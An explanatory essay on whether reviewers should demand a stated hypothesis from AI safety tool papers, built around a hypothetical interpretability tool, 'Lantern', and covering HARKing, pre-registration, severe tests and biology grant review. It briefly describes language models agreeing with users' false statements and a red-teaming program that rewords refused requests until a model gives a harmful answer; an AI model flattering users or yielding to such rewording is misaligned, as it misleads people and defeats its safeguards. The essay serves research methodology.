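# Peer review of AI methods papers that state no hypothesis

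## Hypotheses, methods papers and peer review

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers and funding proposals before a journal, conference or funder accepts them. Many papers test a claim about the world, for instance that a drug lowers blood pressure. A methods paper, also called a tool paper, mainly offers a technique, software, a dataset or a measuring procedure for other researchers to use. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, needs many such tools because researchers must inspect and test a model before they can say much about it.

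A hypothesis requirement is a written rule or unwritten expectation that a paper or proposal state a testable claim before it presents its evidence. This standard was made for papers that test a claim, which raises the question of whether reviewers can fairly apply it to a paper that offers a tool. It is not clear that AI conferences have such a requirement, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a hypothesis.

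### Hypotheses, predictions and engineering claims

Scientists use the word "hypothesis" loosely. *On the scope of scientific hypotheses* (Thompson and Skau, 2023) cites a survey of scientific and philosophical texts that found five meanings: an assumption, a tentative explanation, a tentative cause, a tentative law and a prediction. The paper's own working definition is broad, covering any statement about a natural phenomenon that researchers make before they evaluate it and commit themselves to evaluating.

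Ecologists tend to require more of a hypothesis. Betts, Hadley and colleagues (2021) say in *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* that a research hypothesis includes a possible mechanism or cause. Their example is that trees grow slowly at high elevation because nutrients are scarce there. A prediction is the result that would support the hypothesis, in this case that fertilized trees should grow faster. On their account, the guess that trees higher up will grow slowly, with no cause given, is only a prediction, even if it is called a hypothesis.

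A research question doesn't commit its author to an answer. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for people who study how to select and configure algorithms, describes a hypothesis as a research question plus a theory about the answer. An engineering claim differs from both in stating that a tool does a certain job to a certain standard under certain conditions.

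Suppose a team builds a tool, Lantern, that ranks a language model's internal components by how much each contributed to a given answer. The team tries Lantern on a familiar fault of language models, their tendency to agree with a user who has said something false. The team could present this work in a paper under any of four headings.

| Form | What the Lantern paper would state |
|---|---|
| Research question | Which components lead a model to agree with a user's false statement? |
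| Hypothesis | The model agrees because a few components in its middle layers carry the user's opinion forward and suppress the stored fact. |
| Prediction | With those components switched off, the model will agree with false statements less often and answer neutral questions as well as before. |
| Engineering claim | In 50 small models with a mechanism that the team planted, Lantern puts the planted components in its top ten at least 90% of the time. |

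The hypothesis is a claim about language models, with Lantern as the instrument for testing it, while the engineering claim is about Lantern itself. Either claim can be wrong without the other being wrong. For example, the hypothesis about the middle layers may be wrong even if Lantern ranks components well.

In the philosophy of science, as Thompson and Skau explain, an auxiliary hypothesis is something researchers take as true in order to test something else, such as that the apparatus works as intended. A tool paper tests that assumption.

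Whether a tool paper has a hypothesis depends on the definition. If the Lantern team fixes its 90% threshold in advance and then checks it, the paper comes close to meeting the broad definition, though its subject is software rather than a natural phenomenon. It does not meet the ecologists' definition, because it proposes no cause for anything. A reviewer who complains of a missing hypothesis may mean that the paper explains nothing, which is true of most tool papers and is not a fault, or that it makes no claim anyone could check, which is a fault.

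Engineering claims often have this weakness. Eimer and colleagues warn against the "Our Method Is Better" hypothesis because "better" and "outperforms" are too vague to test. They ask authors to say where, how and why a method works. "Lantern outperforms existing tools" would not meet that standard. The version with the planted mechanisms covers where and how, but not why.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

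Confirmatory research tests a claim that the researchers fixed before they saw the data. Exploratory research looks for patterns or possibilities without such a claim. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) write that confirmatory work usually also needs fresh data and a predefined analysis plan, while exploratory work is deliberately flexible so that researchers don't miss unexpected findings. They consider both essential. Problems arise when researchers present exploratory work as confirmatory, for instance through HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

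Building a tool is neither confirmatory nor exploratory research. While the Lantern team writes, tries and rewrites code, it is not testing a claim about the world or really searching data for patterns. Lange and colleagues therefore apply the two labels only to the study of how a finished method behaves, not to "method creation". But one paper usually reports both the creation and the first evaluation, and they argue that this first evaluation is almost never confirmatory. Their three reasons also apply to Lantern. Nobody yet has evidence about how the tool behaves, so the team lacks the information to plan a strict test. The team knows its own tool better than the rival tools and would like it to win. And it has probably adjusted Lantern on some of the models it later uses to show that Lantern works.

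Writing down a hypothesis first would do little about the team's preference for its own tool and nothing about the reused models. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in two biostatistics journals and found only one that stated explicit hypotheses. They did not count even that one as confirmatory, partly because its authors had proposed some of the methods under test. In 106 of the articles, the authors evaluated a method that they introduced in the same article. Many authors also described results "as expected", so they evidently had expectations that they did not write down.

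The survey covers biostatistics rather than AI, and both journals ask for new methodology. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Position*, which shares several authors with the survey, that most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory but researchers present it as confirmatory. They rely on examples and earlier literature rather than their own count of papers, but their conclusion is consistent with what the survey found in biostatistics.

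Confirmatory research on tools is possible, and Lange and colleagues want more of it. Their sample hypotheses include "Method A is on average X times faster than method B". Such studies suit methods that already exist, much as a large clinical trial follows smaller ones, and are preferably run by people with no stake in the method. On that view, it makes more sense to demand a prespecified hypothesis from a later paper about Lantern than from the first.

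### Three kinds of AI safety tool

Interpretability methods are ways of finding out what happens inside a model. Lantern would be one. A simpler example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect, say, whether the model is processing a true or a false statement.

Evaluation infrastructure is the software, task sets and test environments researchers use to measure what a model can do or tends to do. A typical platform gives the model a sealed-off computer and a list of programming tasks, records every command, and scores the results.

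Red-teaming techniques are ways of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. One is a program that takes a request the model has refused and rewords it hundreds of times. Testers then report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the behaviour they were looking for.

These tools differ a good deal in what counts as working. If the rewording program gets even one harmful answer, the model has that weakness, whatever the reason. A probe that accurately sorts true statements from false ones proves less, because it may be detecting something correlated with truth, such as sentence length. An evaluation platform can run without a fault and still measure the wrong ability. A reviewer who asks for a hypothesis is therefore asking for something much more valuable in some of these cases than in others.

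### How conference review works

AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NeurIPS (2026) describes its review procedure in the handbook for its main track. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices. Reviewers, other researchers who are often authors themselves, rate it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair reads the reviews, leads the discussion, and writes a meta-review that recommends a decision. Senior area chairs check that area chairs apply similar standards, and program chairs oversee the whole process.

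The handbook instructs area chairs to pay more attention to reviewers' comments than to their scores, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says the area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program".

NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers four weeks and authors only five days for a first response, followed by a week of discussion, on a timetable shared by its main track and its evaluations and datasets track. Authors may report new results in that response but may not submit a revised paper, and the original submission remains the basis for the decision. An author whose reviewer wants the paper rebuilt around a hypothesis therefore cannot comply in that round and can only argue against the request.

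The NeurIPS main track, which had 20,518 reviewers, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions (27.4%). These rates are not quotas. The NeurIPS chairs reported that venue space played a negligible role, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that they need not match the acceptance rate.

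Still, many decisions are close. On the NeurIPS scale, a 3 and a 4 both describe a technically solid paper, and they differ in whether the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject. A reviewer's idea of what a proper paper looks like can change that judgment even when no rule supports it. Growth probably makes this worse, because the NeurIPS chairs warned that it brings in less experienced reviewers and that even experienced ones may struggle with new topics.

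Journals give authors more time than conferences do. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accept papers on a rolling schedule outside the conference cycle (NeurIPS, 2026). A journal editor can usually send a paper back for revision and then reconsider it, so a missing test need not lead to rejection.

Grant review differs more because it happens before the work is done. A funding panel cannot check whether Lantern finds the planted components when nobody has built Lantern yet. A hypothesis gives the panel something definite to judge, which a conference reviewer already has in the paper's results. Evidence about how funders treat tool builders therefore does not apply to conferences without further argument.

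### A rule, a habit or a convention

A requirement to state a hypothesis can be a written rule, a habit of reviewers, or a convention about how authors present their work. A field can have any one of these without the others, and each takes a different kind of evidence to establish.

Under the main-track guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, whether others are likely to use its ideas, and whether it introduces new tasks, metrics or methods. The guidelines do not request a hypothesis, and authors choose a contribution type that alters how reviewers apply the criteria. Reviewers judge proposals to run a competition "as infrastructure for advancing the field, not as research papers" (NeurIPS, 2026), but they must still consider whether a clear scientific question motivates the task.

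Rules about hypotheses are a poor guide to practice, though. Betts and colleagues note that some journals and the US National Science Foundation require or strongly encourage hypotheses. Yet only 26% of the 268 ecology and evolution articles they sampled from 1991 to 2015 contained a hypothesis about a mechanism, and the share did not rise. They did not pick their 22 journals for having such a rule, so the figure does not measure compliance, but it does show that a discipline can encourage hypotheses for decades and mostly publish papers without them. The figure does not apply to papers about tools, because the sample excluded methods papers. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, a similar survey of 100 papers in five journals, also excluded them.

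A habit can be seen only in what reviewers do, so the best evidence would be an experiment in which reviewers receive the same work in two versions, like the Lantern paper with and without its hypothesis. Failing that, one could compare reviews of tool papers with reviews of equally good papers that test claims. Public reviews are a biased sample because NeurIPS publishes them for every accepted paper, but for a rejected paper only if its authors agree. If the habit leads to rejections, the reviews that would show it are the ones most likely to be missing.

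ECCV, the European Conference on Computer Vision, asks area chairs to avoid penalizing papers for lacking features that are not central to their declared type. The organizers probably think some reviewers do this, but the instruction does not mention hypotheses. The best-known complaint in machine learning is instead about how reviewers treat purely experimental papers. Herrmann and colleagues endorse a 2022 report by Preetum Nakkiran and Mikhail Belkin that reviewers often want such papers to add "application improvements" or theory. If that is right, a paper with a working new method has an advantage over one that only tests a claim. The report is testimony from people inside the field, not a count of reviews, but it is some evidence against the assumption that reviewers are biased against tools.

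Convention can lead authors to add a presentational hypothesis, one they never set out to test, before any reviewer sees the paper. The Lantern team, for example, might write "we hypothesize that Lantern will identify the relevant components" because papers usually have such a sentence. To detect a presentational hypothesis, an investigator has to compare the paper with what its authors planned. Psychologists can sometimes do so, because many of them register their plans publicly in advance. Thompson and Skau cite one such comparison, in which 18% of the studies had changed a registered hypothesis and 60% had reported their hypotheses selectively. Where authors register nothing, readers have only the finished text and can't tell an invented hypothesis from a real one. In Lantern's case, they would wrongly believe that the tool had passed a test.

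## Arguments for and against requiring a hypothesis

The main argument for requiring a hypothesis is that it makes researchers less likely to present a lucky result as a real finding. Researchers who try many things and report only the one that worked will mislead their readers, and often themselves. If they have to commit to a claim first, they have fewer results to choose from later. How much this helps depends on what they commit to and whether anyone can check that they did so before seeing the results.

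### How repeated tries produce a false success

Suppose the Lantern team has written 20 versions of its tool, none of them better than the existing tool. The team compares each version with the existing tool, using a significance test at the 5% level. Each version then has a 5% chance of seeming better through luck in the choice of models or prompts.

Each version therefore has a 95% chance of correctly failing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false success is the remainder:

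1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

So the team will probably end up with a version that seems to work. If the paper mentions only that version, readers will think the risk of a fluke was 5% when it was 64%.

In practice the versions would share most of their code, and the team would probably run them on the same models, so the tests would not be independent and the risk would usually be lower than 64%. But 20 tries is few for software that a team can change and rerun in an afternoon. With 60 independent tries, the risk is 95%.

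The team could keep the risk at 5% by choosing one version before seeing any results. It could also test all 20 versions at a stricter level, 0.25% each, which keeps the total risk at about 5%. Geneticists who scan whole genomes use very strict thresholds for the same reason. Or the team could pick the best version on one set of models and test only that version on a fresh set.

None of these remedies requires the team to expect a particular result. Fixing the version, the models and the measure of success in advance gives the same protection to a team with no opinion about whether Lantern will win. Adding "we hypothesized that version 14 would do best" after seeing the results gives no protection.

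### Hypothesizing after the results are known

*HARKing* (1998), by the social psychologist Norbert Kerr, gave its name to the practice of presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. His survey data suggested that researchers widely practised some forms of HARKing and widely thought them wrong. Kerr suspected that the harms exceeded the benefits but conceded that this was an open question.

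One problem with HARKing is that it "translates Type 1 errors into theory", a phrase of Kerr's quoted in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021). A Type 1 error is a false success, like the lucky version of Lantern. Other researchers might suspect a fluke if the team reported only that version 14 came out ahead, but they would be more likely to believe the result and build on it if the team also explained why that version was bound to come out ahead.

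Bell and Kampman describe a form of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) in which machine learning researchers try several ideas on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and publish the most promising. This is more ordinary in the field than inventing a psychological theory, which researchers seldom do. Researchers can also choose the dataset or performance measure after seeing which one makes their method look best.

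The choice of measure alone can make a large difference to how successful a model appears. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will repost a social media post. With the same data and the same kind of model, researchers can predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts with almost 100% accuracy, but when they predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. The accuracy is so high because very few posts reach ten reposts, so a model that always answered "no" would also score well. A researcher who tried both measures might publish only the first result and present it as a success.

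The usual safeguard in machine learning doesn't prevent this. Researchers set aside some data as a test set, develop the model on the rest, and use the test set once at the end. This guards against a model that has only memorized its training examples. But Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers can still pick the flattering question during development, and the final score will then overstate the model's performance.

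HARKing is also easy to confuse with fishing, which a hypothesis requirement does less to prevent. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) illustrates the difference with two imaginary researchers in natural language processing (NLP), Ann and Bob, who both expect a certain training technique to beat its rivals. Ann tries it on three datasets, finds that a rival does better, and HARKs by publishing that finding as though she had predicted it. Bob gets the same results but fishes by trying more datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins.

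Ann was dishonest about what she expected, but unlike Bob, she reported what her experiments showed. But Bob did have his hypothesis before he ran his experiments, so he could satisfy a hypothesis requirement without lying. To stop him, a reviewer would need to know which datasets he had planned to use.

Mark Rubin, a psychologist, disputes the case against HARKing more generally. In *The Costs of HARKing*, he examines twelve harms that Kerr listed and argues that they rest on misconceptions, have other causes or lack evidence, or that Kerr overlooked the protection that peer review and public data provide. A blog version opens with the story of a sharpshooter who fires at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and boasts of his aim.

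Rubin is right that a hypothesis isn't false because someone thought of it late, and readers who can see every attempt can judge the result for themselves. In the Lantern example, though, readers see only version 14 and don't know about the other 19. Publishing the code helps, because other people can run version 14 on new models. This gives tool papers a protection that psychology experiments mostly lack, because repeating those requires new volunteers.

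### Why funders and reviewers like hypotheses

Reviewers may also prefer work with a hypothesis because it is easier to judge. Haufe (2013), in *Why do funding agencies favor hypothesis testing?*, looked at how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviews grant proposals. He argues that funders favor hypothesis testing because they can tell good hypothesis-driven proposals from bad ones relatively easily, but have little sense of how to do so for exploratory ones.

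According to Case Western Reserve University, where he taught philosophy, Haufe quotes NIH guidance that a strong application is "driven by a strong, solid hypothesis with clear research objectives". The NIH also told applicants to present their specific aims as steps towards testing that hypothesis.

A hypothesis makes a proposal easier to judge because the applicant has to say what the project will test, how, and what the possible outcomes are. Existing theory gives reviewers some idea of whether the hypothesis is plausible, and a pilot study gives them some idea of whether the test will work. Haufe (2013), in *What makes an exploratory project good?*, says that theory does less to direct exploratory work, so reviewers have less to judge it by. He adds that funders with limited money see such work as riskier.

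This explains the preference but doesn't quite justify it. Haufe doesn't argue that exploratory research is worse, and he planned to develop criteria for judging it. If he is right, reviewers require a hypothesis partly because they lack such criteria. But criteria are available for a tool paper like Lantern's. Reviewers can ask whether Lantern finds planted mechanisms, how it compares with a simple alternative, and whether other people can run it.

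Requiring a hypothesis to make reviewers' work easier also gives applicants a reason to supply one for show. Physics Today's *Pretending to hypothesize* mentions a biomechanics researcher who said he did hypothesis-driven research because of a British funder. His remark helped prompt a survey of the field's papers.

### The dispute within machine learning

Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, make perhaps the clearest case for hypotheses in the field. They say that machine learning papers very rarely state a hypothesis before the experiment or test it statistically. They accept open-ended exploration in the early stages of research, but they don't think that exploring, or reporting that "It works!", is enough to call the work scientific.

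Their model is particle physics. Physicists who look for a new particle compare what the accepted theory predicts with what it would predict if the particle existed. They also list everything else that could shift the measurement, which they call nuisance parameters, and estimate how uncertain each of these is. Forde and Paganini apply the same idea to a new component for a neural network:

observed performance = baseline performance + μ × expected improvement

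If μ is 1, the component helps as much as its inventors predicted. If μ is 0, it doesn't help. The nuisance parameters include the dataset, the training procedure and the random numbers with which training starts. Researchers first run existing models, on separate data, to learn how much these things move the score by themselves. They then look for the values of μ that fit the new results, using a formula for the likelihood of all the data:

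L(μ, ν) = P_x(x; μ, ν) × P_z(z; ν)

Here x stands for the new results, z for the separate runs, and ν for the nuisance parameters. A value of μ is plausible only if it fits x without requiring values of ν that z makes unlikely. For example, if the starting numbers alone can move a score by three points, an improvement of two points is compatible with μ = 0. Forde and Paganini suspect that a significant share of papers claiming record performance report gains within this kind of variation, though they give no count.

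This scheme needs a hypothesis, because μ has no meaning until the researchers have said what improvement they expect. But most of the protection comes from measuring the nuisance parameters, which a team could do without a hypothesis. Forde and Paganini also aim their advice mainly at people who study the basic science of deep learning. They think engineers will benefit too, but they don't say that every engineering paper must take this form.

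Vranješ and Niggemann (2024), in *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research*, go further and start every experiment with a clear, specific and refutable hypothesis. But their definition is broad enough to include the claim that a new method beats an existing one, even if the researchers don't say by how much, and the claim that a method will reach a set score on a set task. Lantern's 90% threshold would qualify, and so would something close to the vague "Our Method Is Better" hypothesis that Eimer and colleagues list as a pitfall. If reviewers applied this definition, almost any tool paper could comply by adding a sentence.

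Herrmann and colleagues, by contrast, think most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory and want researchers to recognize this. They want venues to value exploration that improves understanding, even when it doesn't beat a record. They also want more neutral comparisons of existing methods. They cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method could take almost any rank depending on choices such as the datasets and the performance measure. When a new method ranks first in a comparison run by its inventors, the result is therefore weak evidence that the method is better.

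Herrmann and colleagues disagree with Forde and Paganini most clearly about statistics. Significance tests assume a random sample from a defined population, but nobody has defined the population of all datasets, and benchmarks aren't drawn from it at random. They therefore warn against adding tests routinely, and say that a checklist that asks only whether a test was run is close to the opposite of what they want. This problem also weakens the arithmetic of the 20 versions, because the 5% is only as reliable as the test behind it. Picking the best of many tries is still dangerous, but for many benchmark comparisons no one knows the true figure.

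More recent work has tried to make the distinction between exploration and confirmation usable. Lange and colleagues call exploratory findings that researchers present as tests "pseudo-confirmatory", and suspect that they are fairly common in research on statistical methods. They recommend that journals ask authors to say whether their research was exploratory or confirmatory, how neutral they were towards the methods they compared, and how they arrived at a new method, including the trial and error that usually goes unreported. The last of these may be the most useful for the Lantern paper, because readers who know about the other 19 versions can discount the result for themselves.

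In guidelines from the COSEAL research network, Eimer and colleagues tell researchers to decide at the start whether a project is confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory project needs a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, while an exploratory one needs a goal, a precise account of the setting and a reason why that setting matters. Both kinds need fair comparisons, so researchers should spend as much effort tuning the rival methods as their own and shouldn't choose benchmarks to make their method look good. Eimer and colleagues also encourage researchers to depart from the guidelines when they have a good reason.

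Most of these authors would probably agree that the Lantern paper should say what the team tried, compare Lantern fairly with its rivals, and not claim to have tested anything it didn't. They disagree about whether the paper also needs a prior hypothesis to count as good science. For the first paper about a tool, Herrmann and Lange and their colleagues have the better argument, because a hypothesis would make an early trial look stronger than it is.

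### What pre-registration has achieved

Pre-registration lets a reviewer verify that a hypothesis came before the study. Researchers post their plan on a website that records the date, then run the study and report any changes to the plan. Under a stricter version, the registered report, reviewers judge the plan and promise publication before anyone knows the results. Forde and Paganini wanted a machine learning workshop to try this. They cited a study of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results.

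*The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) reports that several workshops tried pre-registration, first on a small scale in computer vision in 2019 and then at NeurIPS in 2020, where Paganini was one of the organizers. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the website of the 2021 edition, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages with no experimental results, and reviewers considered whether the planned experiments could prove or disprove one or more hypotheses. After acceptance, the authors ran the experiments and could submit a full paper for the proceedings. Reviewers then checked mainly that the authors had honestly tried to follow the plan.

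This was a written hypothesis requirement at a small AI venue, and it did not exclude tools. One of the ten proposals that the workshop accepted in 2021 is about feature-importance methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer and are closely related to Lantern. Of the 23 full papers in the NeurIPS (2020) proceedings, one tests the "genomic bottleneck" hypothesis, which starts from the fact that a genome is too small to specify all of a brain's wiring, but others present a video-tracking method or a practical guide to a family of algorithms.

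The pre-registration workshops showed that authors will submit machine learning papers without results and that reviewers will accept them, but not that the resulting papers were more reliable. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 edition a successful pilot and mentioned requests for a repeat, but they didn't report how many hypotheses had failed or compare the papers with ordinary ones. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues doubted that the workshops had led to publications or changed what researchers do. They overlooked the workshops' published proceedings, but they seem to have been right to doubt that research practice had changed.

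Hofman and colleagues offer more direct evidence, though on a small scale. They gave machine learning researchers a short registration form to use on a sample prediction problem and interviewed them about it. Several participants might have overestimated how well their models worked if they had not followed the form. Researchers use it to record the research question, the outcome, the data, the performance measure and the rival methods before training begins, and details of the model before the final test. The form has no separate entry for a hypothesis, so any benefit came from settling the comparison in advance.

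*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed different preregistration forms for different kinds of paper. Researchers running an experiment would state their hypotheses or key assumptions, while those building a dataset would explain why they were collecting it, how they would choose the material and how they would label it. This seems a sensible model for tool papers, since it asks for a plan but lets the contents depend on the kind of paper.

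Søgaard and colleagues reply with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, mostly about how pre-registration could backfire. Researchers might choose safe hypotheses, register a plan after secretly looking at the data, or claim an idea and never follow it up. These are possibilities rather than findings, but they also make a logical argument about what a failed test shows. Most NLP hypotheses say that some way of building a system helps. One good result can support such a hypothesis, but one bad result is hardly any evidence that no way of building the system helps. If a registered test of Lantern fails, other researchers learn that this version failed on these models, which is useful but less than a doctor would learn from a failed drug trial.

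They propose requiring pre-registration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decisions. Other authors could skip it, and authors who strayed from their plan could relabel their work as exploratory. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, suggests something similar for AI safety, and a venue for negative results.

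### Hidden hypotheses and room to explore

Some scientists think the dispute is confused because every study has a hypothesis, acknowledged or not. In *Hypothesis-Free?*, the biologist Steven Wiley responds to a younger colleague who described his own work as "discovery-driven" and free of hypotheses. Wiley argues that all biological research is hypothesis-driven, though sometimes only implicitly. Even a genome sequencing project depends on hypotheses, he says, because researchers who use the data assume that certain genes share an evolutionary history.

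This argument has some merit. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also say that papers reporting NLP experiments typically have at least one hypothesis, even if it is not always labeled as one. Lantern, too, depends on assumptions, such as that a model's answer comes from a few components rather than from thousands that each contribute a little. Its rankings would mean little if that were wrong, so the team would do well to state the assumption and test it.

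But Wiley's argument doesn't support a hypothesis requirement, because if all research has a hypothesis, having one can't distinguish good papers from bad ones. In his own example, the hypothesis of a common history comes from the people who compare the genes, who may do so years after others sequenced the genome. Similarly, the people who built Lantern need not have a hypothesis, even if a researcher who uses it next year has one about why models flatter their users.

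A different objection is that a hypothesis gets in the way of discovery. Thompson, Wright and Bissett argue in *Open exploration* that good confirmatory work restricts a researcher's choices, such as which cases to include and how to analyse them, while good exploration takes advantage of that freedom. They complain that the standard format of a scientific paper encourages authors to pretend that they knew the right hypothesis all along. They would prefer authors to describe some of their exploration in a separate part of the paper and post the rest in a public archive.

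The journal eLife published the reviewers' objections along with the essay. One reviewer, a biologist, saw little pressure to present work as confirmatory and a good deal of pressure to be novel. The reviewer also thought that a separate section for exploratory work would stigmatize it, and that readers of an archive couldn't tell a real negative result from a badly run experiment. Another reviewer agreed with the essay that scientists favored confirmatory work, but blamed funders, journals and their reviewers. The disagreement suggests that the pressure to have a hypothesis varies between fields, so a complaint from psychologists is weak evidence about AI conferences.

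A team clearly needs flexibility while it is still building a tool, because it couldn't get to version 14 if it had to commit to version 1. This objection to requiring a hypothesis is much weaker once the tool is finished, because the team can then freeze it and say how it will test it. Freezing the tool too early is also a problem. *Spending Less Time on Hypothesis Testing* (2020), a paper by psychologists, warns that researchers who test a hypothesis before doing the groundwork fill the gaps with arbitrary defaults, and then can't tell what the result means for their theory. Building and checking an instrument like Lantern is part of that groundwork.

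### Severe and easy tests

Even when a hypothesis did come before the results, the test may be so easy that passing it is weak evidence. Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022) say in *Means to valuable exploration* that a test confirms a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false.

Lantern's engineering claim is that, in 50 small models, it puts the planted components in its top ten at least 90% of the time. If each model has 11 components and only one is planted, a tool that ranked components at random would put the planted one in its top ten 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. It would have about a 70% chance of reaching the 90% threshold across the 50 models. If each model has 200 components, the random tool would succeed in only about 5% of them and would have practically no chance of reaching the threshold. The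 team could state an identically worded hypothesis on the same date in both cases, but passing would be meaningful evidence that Lantern works only if the models had 200 components.

Preregistering an easy test doesn't make it harder to pass. Höfler and colleagues say that registration has no logical bearing on a study's quality. They still think psychologists should accept only registered analyses as confirmatory, because registration is the best available check on whether researchers changed the plan to suit the results. That check works only if someone compares the paper with the plan. A PLOS blog post describes a study of preregistered research in which 14 papers reported unregistered analyses, and only 3 of them disclosed this.

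A reviewer of the Lantern paper would learn more by asking how a random or very simple tool would have done than by asking for a hypothesis. The answer would show how hard the test was, and the team can still provide it after the work is done, when it is too late to form a prior hypothesis.

### Selective comparisons and wrong measurements

In a tool paper, a hypothesis requirement is best suited to catching selective comparison. The Lantern team might report only the version, rival, group of models or performance measure that made the tool look good. Readers would notice this if the team had to fix all of these in advance and prove that it had. The requirement must cover the whole comparison, though, because "Lantern will beat the existing tool" still lets the team behave like Bob and look for models on which it does.

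Even a detailed plan can allow unfair tuning. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. The team could register every dataset and measure, leave the competing tool on its default settings, and outperform it as predicted. To prevent that, the plan would also have to specify how much tuning each tool gets.

Stating a hypothesis doesn't prevent researchers from measuring the wrong thing. Hofman and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to predict depression in teenagers from a large survey. The survey has several questions that might indicate depression, such as how happy or hopeless a student feels. If the researcher commits to the question about hopelessness in advance, nobody can accuse them of switching to whichever question gave the best score. But that question may still be a poor measure of depression,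 and the model may be very good at predicting something else.

The same can happen to Lantern. It may rank components by how active they are, and the mechanisms the team planted may happen to be unusually active. Lantern would then pass the planted test every time, on fresh models and at a threshold fixed a year in advance. On an ordinary language model, it would point to active components that have little to do with the answer. Herrmann and colleagues find it puzzling that machine learning researchers have given so little attention to this question of validity. It is also the main concern in studies of whether AI benchmarks measure the abilities they name.

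Someone can find the fault only by planting a quiet mechanism, or by switching off the components that Lantern ranks highest and checking whether the model's answer changes. A reviewer can request either experiment without mentioning a hypothesis.

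## Biology: grant review, genome projects and gene studies

Biologists have argued for decades about whether research needs a hypothesis, usually when funding was at stake. Some of the disputed projects are now old enough to judge by their results, which isn't yet true of most AI safety tools.

### What grant panels expect

Milner (2018), in *Newton didn't frame hypotheses. Why should we?*, recalls a funding panel on which another reviewer called a proposal "not hypothesis driven" and graded it "Very Good", which was low enough in that competition to prevent funding. Milner, a chemical engineer, says the proposal did contain hypotheses, but they weren't flagged with bold sentences beginning "We hypothesize".

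He could find no official source for the reviewer's demand. The word "hypothesis" appeared nowhere in the National Science Foundation's guide to writing and reviewing proposals, and only once in the NIH's. Yet grant-writing experts told applicants to build proposals around hypotheses or risk rejection for "fishing expeditions", the usual insult for collecting data in the hope of finding something.

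This is one man's memory of one meeting, and he doesn't name the agency. "Unwritten" also fits the National Science Foundation better than the NIH. Haufe, who thinks funders like hypotheses because they are easy to judge, quotes NIH guidance that openly asked for one. But Betts and colleagues list the National Science Foundation among the bodies that require or encourage hypotheses, so perhaps some of its programmes ask for one even though its general guide doesn't.

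Philosophers of science who compared the guidelines of the NIH, the National Science Foundation and a British biology funder in 2009 thought all three leaned towards hypothesis testing. The funders did have grants for exploratory work, but tended to treat it as preparation for the real research. The philosophers worried that this would stop researchers from moving back and forth between exploring and testing later in a project. They looked only at written guidelines, though, and the reviewer in Milner's story went beyond what his agency had written.

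Milner thinks the habit spread from molecular biology and medicine. Researchers in those fields often give an organism a drug and measure an indirect response, and the results are so noisy that the researchers can conclude little without statistically testing a definite claim. Physical scientists can more often simplify what they study or build an instrument to observe it better. For example, astronomers have tested many hypotheses with the Hubble Space Telescope, which was not built to test a particular one.

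His other example, the detectors that found gravitational waves, is less convincing. He says hypotheses didn't drive that work "except in the obvious sense" that Einstein's theory predicts the waves. That exception is large, because the builders knew from the theory what their instrument had to pick up and could therefore tell whether it was good enough. Builders of a tool like Lantern need something similar, which is why planted mechanisms are so useful to them.

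### A written requirement in Chile

Under its rules, Chile's main fund for basic research, FONDECYT, supported only projects that would lead to new knowledge or applications by verifying working hypotheses. Its 1998 application form had a section called "Working hypothesis".

In that round the neuroscientist Pedro Maldonado won three years of funding to test the temporal correlation hypothesis, which says that the brain can tell which shapes and edges belong to the same object because neurons responding to parts of one object fire at the same moment. Earlier experimenters had mostly shown simple patterns to animals that were under anaesthetic or had learned to stare at one point. Maldonado wanted to record from alert cats as they looked freely at pictures of natural scenes.

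Much of the money went into a laboratory that could do this. He budgeted about $90,000 for running costs, including surgery, animal care and parts for home-made electrodes, and $33,000 for equipment such as an eye tracker. A year later he told another funder that the same equipment would serve many future projects. The cats did not look around much, so he switched to monkeys. His best results were about what neurons do when the eyes move, which had been only the last of his three aims.

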